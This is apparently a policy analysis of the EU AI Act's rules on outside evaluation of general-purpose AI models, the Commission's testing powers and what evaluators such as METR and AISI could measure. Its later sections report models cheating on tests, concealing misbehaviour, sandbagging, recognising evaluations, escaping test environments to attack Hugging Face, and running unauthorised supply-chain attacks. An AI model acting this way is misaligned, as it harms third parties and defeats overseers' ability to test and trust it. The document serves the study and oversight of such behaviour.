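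The submission proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only if the model posed risks beyond those of existing models, the provider lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and qualified outsiders were available.

The two exemptions in the final text resemble the first and third of these conditions. The final text omits the second, so a provider with excellent staff still needs an outside evaluator. It also makes outside evaluation a commitment, while the submission proposed only encouraging it. For security, however, the final text requires independent outside validation only if a signatory's own expertise is inadequate. The drafters evidently trusted competent staff to check their company's security without outside help, but not to judge the dangers of its models.

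The industry groups have a strong legal argument against reading Article 55 as a duty to hire outside evaluators, but the argument is weaker against the Code. A code that merely repeated the Act would not help anyone comply with it, so the Code has to specify methods that the Act leaves open. Outside evaluation is one plausible method for assessing systemic risk. Whether the drafters should have made it the default is a fair question, since the legislators had left the choice open, but signing the Code is voluntary.

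### The case for a stronger rule

Soon after the third draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued for a stricter requirement in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement for the think tank Interface. They proposed that the Code require outside assessment by default, exempting only companies that could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search.

Soder and Oueslati's main argument is about incentives. Testers of general-purpose models have a lot of freedom in choosing their methods, and a company that tests its own product can use this freedom, deliberately or not, to get a reassuring answer. They compare this to letting students write and grade their own exams, and cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where conflicts of interest undermined internal checks.

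They also claim that the EU requires outside assessment in all safety-critical industries, from medical devices to boilers. That claim is too broad, since the AI Act itself lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess themselves. Their better example is the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to undergo an outside audit every year. The EU introduced that requirement even though few assessors had experience with such platforms. However, it is mostly a precedent for audits, not for tests of a model.

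Some advocates of outside assessment answer the worry that it would stifle innovation by arguing that Europe's opportunity lies mainly in building products on top of other companies' models. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small software firm has to accept a large AI company's model on the terms offered. With independent test results, the firm would know what it was buying. Testing would cost little for developers that spend millions or billions on training, whereas making every small customer check the model would be expensive and wasteful. The cost argument is persuasive, but it assumes that customers would see the results, which the final Code does not guarantee.

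The two sides largely agreed that qualified assessors were scarce but drew opposite conclusions. The industry submission cited the shortage as a reason to keep outside assessment optional. Soder and Oueslati expected a requirement to create demand that would draw new organisations into the field. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors and governments to help fund them. Under their plan, the search exemption would apply until there were enough assessors.

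The final text is close to their proposal, since 20 business days are four weeks, though this does not show that the drafters took the idea from them. The biggest difference is the exemption for similar models, which reduces demand for evaluators but directs it towards the models most likely to bring new risks. The Code also differs in giving the search period only as an example.

Whether the rule will create a market for evaluators depends largely on how the AI Office treats a signatory's failed search for one. If it accepts such failures easily, a laboratory deciding whether to hire more biologists cannot count on much extra work. If it asks each signatory when it started looking, whom it contacted and what terms it offered, signatories will have a reason to book evaluators months in advance, and laboratories can plan for that demand.

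### What "voluntary" means

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a model with systemic risk must comply with the Act. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to show compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. It does not guarantee compliance, and the third draft stated that following the Code would not be conclusive evidence of it.

A signatory that ignored the duty in Appendix 3.5 to hire an outside evaluator could no longer use the Code to show that its evaluations were adequate. It would not automatically have broken the law, but it would have to convince the Commission in some other way, which would be harder.

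By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing and Meta had refused, according to the project page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted the rule on outside evaluators but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

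A company that has not signed the Code does not have to use outside evaluators or prove that it searched for any, but it must still show by other means that its evaluations reflect the state of the art and that it has properly assessed and reduced systemic risks. The obvious way is to compare its practices with the Code and explain why any differences do not matter. On outside evaluation, Meta might argue that its internal testers are independent enough from the teams building the model, have full access to it and use better methods than any available outsider. If the Commission accepted this argument, Meta could comply without an outside test.

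The Commission can also give the Code general validity throughout the EU through an implementing act. The Decoder's reporter thought this would make the external tests legally binding. But the Act's preamble lets providers who do not wish to rely on a code show compliance by "adequate alternative means". If that option remained, general validity would still not strictly require providers to hire an outside evaluator.

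### How signatories have applied the rule

There is little public evidence of how signatories have used Appendix 3.5, partly because they justify going without an outside evaluator in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. They publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must include high-level results and a description of the safeguards, but it need not mention a failed search for an evaluator. Signatories do not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe. People outside the Commission therefore cannot count how often signatories have used either exemption.

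In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute used the Code's rules on evaluators and their resources as a benchmark for external testing at eight AI companies. It compared one recent model from each, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4. The results are useful for comparing companies, but less so for judging whether signatories follow the rules. Of these four models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came from signatories and were released after the Commission published the final Code. Meta had refused to sign, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on the market.

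Even for those models, an outside test would not show that the Code had made a difference, because leading developers were already using external evaluators before they signed. Better evidence would be a signatory starting to use outside evaluators for a risk it had previously tested alone, or postponing a release because an evaluator needed more time.

The first year was also a poor test of the exemptions, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules. In August 2026, once it could, it sent out requests for information. The companies' answers may give it a clearer view of how they test their models, but those answers go to the Commission, not the public.

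## The Commission's own power to test a model

If the AI Office doubts what a company reports about its own tests, it can test the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. Articles 91, 93 and 101 govern what can happen before and after such a test. The Commission settled many of the practical details in a regulation of July 2026.

### From a question to a test

An evaluation will normally begin with a request for documents. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask any provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the provider complies. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

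Suppose that in January 2027 the AI Office reads Marram's report on Tern and sees that no outsider tested the model for biological risks. It asks Marram for the logs of its internal biology tests, and Marram sends a two-page summary instead.

The Office can now consider running its own tests on Tern. *Article 92* allows this on two grounds. The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the answers to an information request were insufficient. Marram's summary would probably count as insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without an earlier request. An alert from the scientific panel is the typical reason, but the Act does not require one.

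Before it evaluates a model, the Office has to consult the AI Board, the body of member state representatives, but the Board has no veto. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards, which could make the evaluation unnecessary. If Marram produced the missing logs and they were in order, the Office could no longer test Tern on the ground that it lacked information about compliance, although it could still do so to investigate systemic risk.

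If doubts remain, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access to the model. The decision must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Commission staff can then run the tests, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Act sets no timetable for any of these steps, so an evaluation could take weeks or most of a year.

### Measures and fines

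Suppose the experts find that a few simple rephrasings get past Tern's filters, and that Tern then gives real help with growing a pathogen. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply with such a request faces a fine.

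Marram could offer commitments instead, such as stricter filters and a new outside test of biology before each major update. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter. One company might therefore be legally required to use outside evaluators, even though the Act does not require this of companies in general.

Whether the Commission has evaluated a model affects which of these measures it can take. Article 93 lets it request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation and with the EU representatives of foreign providers, but does not mention Article 55, which imposes the duty to evaluate. If the Commission merely thinks that Marram's own tests were poor, it can fine Marram for breaching Article 55, but it has no express power to order better tests. It can request mitigation measures only after it has evaluated the model. Restricting or withdrawing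 a model does not require an evaluation, but is a far more drastic step.

*Article 101* limits fines to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. If Marram's turnover is €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million. The same limit applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, misleads the Commission or refuses access to its model.

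Before fining a provider, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and hear its response. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Why this is not routine testing

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model but does not require it to. A model may never be evaluated if its provider submits good documentation and no one on the scientific panel is concerned about it.

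The Office could nevertheless decide to evaluate every new model with systemic risk, because the Act lets it investigate systemic risk without suspecting a particular company. It would have to consult the Board and give reasons each time, and it would need enough staff. This would amount to routine testing, but the Office could stop at any time, and no one could complain that a model had gone untested.

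CCIA Europe (2026), the European branch of the trade association that had criticised the Code of Practice, wanted the Commission to treat access to a model as a last resort. That fairly describes tests for compliance, which have to follow an unsuccessful request for information, but not tests for systemic risk, which don't require one. The Commission did not add the phrase "last resort".

The AI Office has shown some interest in going further. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an AI Office workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, which presumably means evaluations by people who work inside the company.

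### What the Commission can demand to see

Article 92 gives few details about the form of access. It mentions APIs, through which software sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

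Under this regulation, the Commission can demand a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. It can also demand source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Its access may match or exceed that of the provider's own employees.

Each kind of access allows different checks. Through an API, the experts in the example would see only Tern's replies. With the weights, they could train Tern to stop refusing and then measure how well it answers biology questions. With access to the hosting infrastructure, they could check that the version they tested is the one customers use.

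The regulation also lets the Commission specify how fast the connection must be and how many queries it must handle. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

CCIA Europe called the access in the draft unlimited and disproportionate, and wanted APIs to be the preferred method. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), another business association, AI & Partners, objected that employee-level access varies from company to company. The association proposed limiting access to what was necessary and proportionate to the evaluation's objectives. The final regulation keeps the reference to employee-level access and requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is close to that proposal but easier for the Commission to satisfy.

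The Commission may also require a provider to switch off any logging that could track what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation reliable and confidential. A company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the consultation, welcomed the provision for this reason.

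The draft would have let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" logging. CCIA Europe wanted this provision deleted, arguing that companies need logs to protect their models, which Article 55 requires them to do. The Commission kept the provision and cut only the words "and remove".

An incident in July 2026 strengthened the industry's objection. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. If a model escaped while the Commission's experts were testing it with the provider's logging switched off, a similar reconstruction might depend on the experts' own records, which the regulation does not require them to keep.

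### Who tests on the Commission's behalf

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert carried out for the Commission. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert.

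For example, the biology laboratory that was too busy to test Tern in November 2026 was working for two of Marram's competitors, and is free from February 2027. The Commission would have to take those contracts into account, but could still judge the laboratory independent and appoint it.

The Future of Life Institute's proposal would have replaced much of this discretion with fixed rules. It would have barred experts with current ties to any provider, including contracts, research funding and free computing power. Past ties would not have counted until August 2028, because few people are qualified and many of them work for AI companies. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would have excluded an expert. The laboratory could therefore have tested Tern in February 2027, once its contracts had ended, but not in a similar situation two years later.

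The Commission can find experts by publishing a call for expressions of interest, appointing people from a standing list based on such a call, or using the EU's ordinary procedures for awarding contracts. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel, although CCIA Europe objected that the Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations.

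CCIA Europe's worry about impartiality is more convincing. A panel member who voted for an alert about Tern could later test whether the alert was justified, and the regulation does not rule this out.

Marram could send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert. The Commission may dismiss an expert if there is serious doubt about their independence, if they fail to protect confidential information, or if the provider's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that they do not meet the Act's criteria.

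### Interim measures

The Act allows the Commission to order interim measures without waiting for an evaluation if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. Such an order can keep a model off the market.

CCIA Europe argued that this goes beyond the Act, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that its parent law lacks. The argument is serious because the regulation's legal basis is the Commission's mandate to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. The power to restrict or withdraw models comes from Article 93, which contains no such mandate and provides for requests rather than the orders the regulation allows. The Commission could reply that an interim order only speeds up what Article 93 already allows, and a court may eventually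 have to decide.

CCIA Europe also complained that providers had no right to be heard before an interim order. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the Act already gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation where needed (recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*).

Uuk criticised the same provision for being too narrow. The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. He called this limit arbitrary because investigations of complex models can take a long time and a danger may emerge during them. The limit is still in the final text.

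The restriction on interim orders has a limited effect, because the Commission can still use Article 93 after opening proceedings to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. But officials who think they may need an interim order have a reason to delay opening proceedings, which the drafters probably did not intend.

### What changed after the March draft

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. The Future of Life Institute made seven recommendations, with the following outcomes.

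| Recommendation | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Stricter rules on experts, including public declarations of interest, a 12-month wait before joining a provider, and compulsory dismissal if an expert's independence is compromised | Partly adopted. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission may dismiss them. The regulation itself requires neither publication nor a waiting period. |
| Interim measures that expressly cover models already on the market and remain available after proceedings open | Not adopted |
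| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a provider whose model they use | No specific rule. A complainant would have to rely on the general protection of confidential information. |
| Grounds and limits for periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies | Not adopted. The regulation mentions these payments but sets neither. |
| Published summaries of evaluation findings, and a formal way for outsiders to submit evidence | Not adopted |
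| Evaluation periods that reflect the model's complexity and risk | Not adopted. The regulation sets no minimum. |
| Access to the model both with and without its safeguards | Not mentioned, but the Commission can demand access to everything it needs for the evaluation. |

The clearest case of a comment that may have changed the text concerns the declaration of interest. Uuk had pointed out that the Commission already required such declarations from members of the scientific panel under a separate regulation, and the final text cites the same article of that regulation.

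Industry gained about as much. Providers now have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, although CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. They also have the right to raise concerns about an expert, which CCIA Europe had requested. The Commission dropped the words "at any time" from the rule on reopening closed cases, though it can still reopen them.

Of the rejected recommendations, the one on publication probably matters most to people outside the Commission. The regulation lets the Commission ask which parts of a decision contain business secrets, which suggests the Commission expects to disclose some decisions. But an evaluation that found nothing wrong might end without any public decision. Customers would then not learn that the model had passed, and researchers could not judge whether the test was any good.

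The lack of a minimum duration is less serious in an Article 92 evaluation than when a company hires an outside evaluator. The company has an interest in a short test, but under Article 92 the Commission decides how long it needs. Staff shortages or political pressure might still lead the Commission to allow too little time, but the company cannot cut the test short on its own.

### Models that are not yet on the market

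Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This is doubtful for an entirely new model.

Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models. The Act's definition of these models, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The European Commission also says in its Q&A that the rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market. Article 92 therefore seems not to cover a model that has never left the company's laboratory.

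The Act evidently expects companies to do some things before release, which is an argument that the Commission can test unreleased models. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development, and a company may have to notify the Commission of a model that it is still training. However, the Commission can check afterwards whether companies did these things, without access to the unreleased model.

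The interim measures can prevent a company from making a model available. The Act uses "making available" for any commercial supply of a model in the EU, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, so such an order can also stop further sales of a model that is already released. The measures therefore do not necessarily support the press reports, and in any case the regulation cannot extend the Act.

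The Commission has a better argument for testing an unreleased version when it comes from the same large training run as a model already on the market. The Commission treats the two as one model, so it could plausibly request access to both. The provider might reply that the exclusion applies because the new version is still in development. No court has ruled on this.

The escapes from test environments over the summer have made it a practical question whether the Act applies during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this.

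The official's view is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. A company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, which does not happen when a model breaks into someone's servers. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the escaped models were versions of ones already on sale.

The Commission's power to test Tern therefore depends on the release date. In November 2026, while outside laboratories are testing Tern, the AI Office could ask to join in and Marram could agree. If Marram refused, the Commission would have trouble defending a fine in court. From 14 December, when Tern goes on sale, Marram has to give access if the Commission requests it on one of the two grounds. The power mostly lets the Commission check models that people are already using, so it is a poor substitute for outside testing before release.

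### The first requests

The Commission began to use its powers within weeks of receiving them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August 2026 that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. A legal commentary on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but if Borak's report is accurate, at least some had arrived by 26 August.

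According to the Mondaq article, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered safety and security, monitoring after release, and independent external evaluations, so outside testing was among the first things the Commission formally asked about. The Commission did not name the recipients of this second set, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models.

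Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that in these requests the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used external experts to test their models. She called this an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

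Taken literally, her statement goes further than the Act, which does not clearly require outside testers. It is roughly accurate for signatories of the Code of Practice, apart from the exemptions. A remark to the press does not bind the Commission or a court, but hers suggests that a company that tested a very capable model entirely in-house should expect questions, even if it never signed the Code.

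Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October about incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations during tests. On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents to the Commission, but that it had learned of some from the press and still lacked an overall picture.

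The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

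No evaluation under Article 92 had become public by then. The spokesperson's statement is fairly good evidence that the Commission had not started one in response to these incidents. The lack of news is weaker evidence about other companies, because the Commission does not have to announce an evaluation or publish its results.

Formal proceedings would not necessarily change this. They are a step towards a fine, and the Commission can complete them without testing anything. The main issue in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases is how well the companies contained their own tests, and the Commission is likely to learn more about that from logs and internal emails than from a new test of the models. The August questions about external evaluators are more likely to lead to a first evaluation. If a company cannot show that its testing was adequate, its answer will be insufficient, which is the condition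 for the Commission to test the model for compliance.

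## What outside evaluators have been able to test in practice

Much of what outsiders know about the most capable models comes from tests that their developers agreed to. METR, a research non-profit, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, have published detailed accounts of such tests. Both also report what they could not find out.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR used the model through an API, so the weights stayed with OpenAI. OpenAI also let METR read the model's full chain of thought and answered a questionnaire about risks.

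METR wanted to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. But Sol cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden shortcuts. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

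| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This conclusion is probably right, but it rests partly on scores that OpenAI itself supplied.

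In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities, so the problem is not limited to Sol or to METR's tasks.

METR focused on Sol's capabilities and spent less effort on how it tended to behave. METR still noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about similar incidents inside the company. METR found this disclosure somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably catch worse ones too.

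That reasoning only works while models misbehave openly. If a later model showed fewer faults, it might be better behaved or just better at avoiding detection. METR says a traditional test before release cannot determine which is true, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, although it called the arrangement an excellent step forward.

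### Cyber tests that models outgrew

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, before its release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

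The second kind of test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In a range called The Last Ones, the model had to take over a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It completed all 32 steps in three of the attempts, and was the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

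Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI learned little about how well it can attack that equipment.

The ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. It also did not find the model's upper limit, because performance was still improving when the token budget ran out.

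A month later, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the first success on Cooling Tower is harder to explain that way. An outside evaluator who tests an early checkpoint may therefore underestimate the version the company eventually sells.

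By then the shorter tests had nearly stopped being useful. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Evaluators can conclude from such a result that a model is very capable, but they can't measure the limit of its ability.

AISI responded by building Zero Energy, a harder range with better security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected the range to defeat every model released in 2026. In December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts. The older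 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

This test also had weaknesses. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the range had automated protection but no security team responding to alerts, and that AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in defences because they worked badly in the simulation.

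Irregular, another outside evaluator, reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two evaluators' findings may be compatible, given the gaps in AISI's network. But a regulator who read only Irregular's findings would have a noticeably different picture of the model from one who read only AISI's, which is an argument for using more than one evaluator.

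### Testing what a model does unasked

In September, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra, while working on a security task, would attack targets outside the task. The tests ran before the model's release, entirely in simulation, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks turned off.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which involves planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked others.

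GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. That note makes the behaviour look less like an honest misunderstanding, and an evaluator who saw only the model's actions would have missed it.

AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. It may then have attacked more freely because it believed nothing was real, or held back because it suspected a test. The 29.2% figure is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more prone to such attacks than its predecessors under the same conditions, but it does not estimate how often the public version would attack, because that version has its filters on.

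AISI also had the advantage of knowing what to look for, because models had attempted similar attacks in earlier incidents. It calls detecting entirely new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

### How access changes the result

The Code of Practice does not specify what "adequate" access means for a particular test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares the options for access and what each can reveal.

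To see the differences, suppose an outside laboratory runs the mock-network test from the first section on Marram's model, Tern. It starts with the public version and simple black-box access, so it can only send inputs and read outputs. In fifty runs, Tern refuses the task forty times and retrieves the file twice. The laboratory has learned something about Tern's safeguards but very little about its ability, because Tern might have succeeded in many of the runs it refused.

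Marram then provides a version without safeguards. Tern now attempts the task every time and succeeds in twelve of fifty runs.

Next, Marram lets the laboratory read Tern's chain of thought. In eight of the thirty-eight failures, Tern wrote that the network looked like a test and stopped early. The laboratory cannot tell how many of those eight runs would otherwise have succeeded, but the 24% success rate is probably too low.

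Finally, the laboratory gets permission to fine-tune Tern, which means training it further on examples the laboratory chooses. After some training on successful break-ins, Tern retrieves the file in thirty of fifty runs, fifteen times as many as in the first test. This result is the best estimate of what a skilled attacker could do with a stolen copy.

Charnock and colleagues use "black-box" more broadly, to include access to the chain of thought and to versions of the model without safeguards, because the evaluator still cannot look inside the model. They use "grey-box" for access that lets the evaluator fine-tune the model or see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token.

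Those probabilities can greatly reduce the testing needed. If a model begins a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who asks a hundred times will miss it about nine times out of ten, but one who has the probabilities could see the risk directly.

White-box access also lets evaluators see and change all of the model's internal states, and gives them more control over fine-tuning. They can use it to look for abilities that never appear in the model's answers. The company does not have to hand over a copy of the weights, since evaluators can work on its premises or through a special API. The evidence for the value of white-box access comes from models whose weights are public. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model, so it is uncertain how much it would add there.

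They combine these options into three levels and match each to a standard of practice mentioned in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Suggested use | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs, outputs and reasoning, with or without safeguards | Minimal | Minor updates, models with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning and token probabilities | Substantial | Large increases in capability | "State of the art" |
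| 3 | Also full view and control of internal states | Comprehensive | Very large increases, or releases that depend on the result | "More innovative" |

The match with the Code is the researchers' interpretation, and they concede that others may read it differently, but it still provides a useful scale. On that scale, the access to GPT-5.6 Sol that METR lists was at the lowest level, even though it included the model's full reasoning and a version without the usual restrictions.

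The information in the third column helps evaluators interpret their own results. At the minimal level, a company might only confirm that its internal tests don't contradict the evaluators' findings, as OpenAI once did for METR. At the highest level, it would share its full test reports and transcripts, so that evaluators could see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

An evaluator with deeper access might work out parts of a model's design from the token probabilities, or leak a method for getting past its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements, and that level 2 access is already feasible. Their argument is mostly convincing, but METR's experience suggests that a non-disclosure agreement can also give the company a veto over some of the findings.

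### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse than it could. This is another reason to distrust low scores, since a model that fails to break into a network may have failed on purpose.

Even without sandbagging, a model that acts honestly because it suspects it is being tested gives no evidence about how it acts at other times. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo, an evaluator that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised this concern about the model's low rates of deception.

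Models can pick up clues that they are being evaluated. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. In an experiment AISI described in April, an open-source agent in a sealed environment identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of its research history, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

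Access to a model's reasoning helps evaluators as long as the model writes down what it suspects. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against their chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to leave its intentions out of its reasoning. If the reasoning stops being informative, evaluators would need to fine-tune the model or examine its internal states, and companies rarely let them do either.

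### Time and cost

Outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of the Code's example of 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had allowed more than 20. They argue that evaluators with less than about three weeks can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Over a longer period, however, the company may change the model so much that the evaluators end up testing something other than what it releases.

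Computing costs are low. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At those rates, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost about $2,000 and GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs about $4,700. GPT-6 Astra's runs would have taken almost three weeks one after another, so an evaluator with a week of access would need to run several at once.

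Most of the expense comes from preparing the tests. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. For its shorter cyber tests, AISI also timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks to find out how hard they were. An evaluator can spread these costs over every model it tests, but only until models become too capable for the test to measure, which in this case happened sooner than AISI expected.

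The number of people involved is harder to establish. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, doesn't list how many staff worked on the evaluation or how many days it took.

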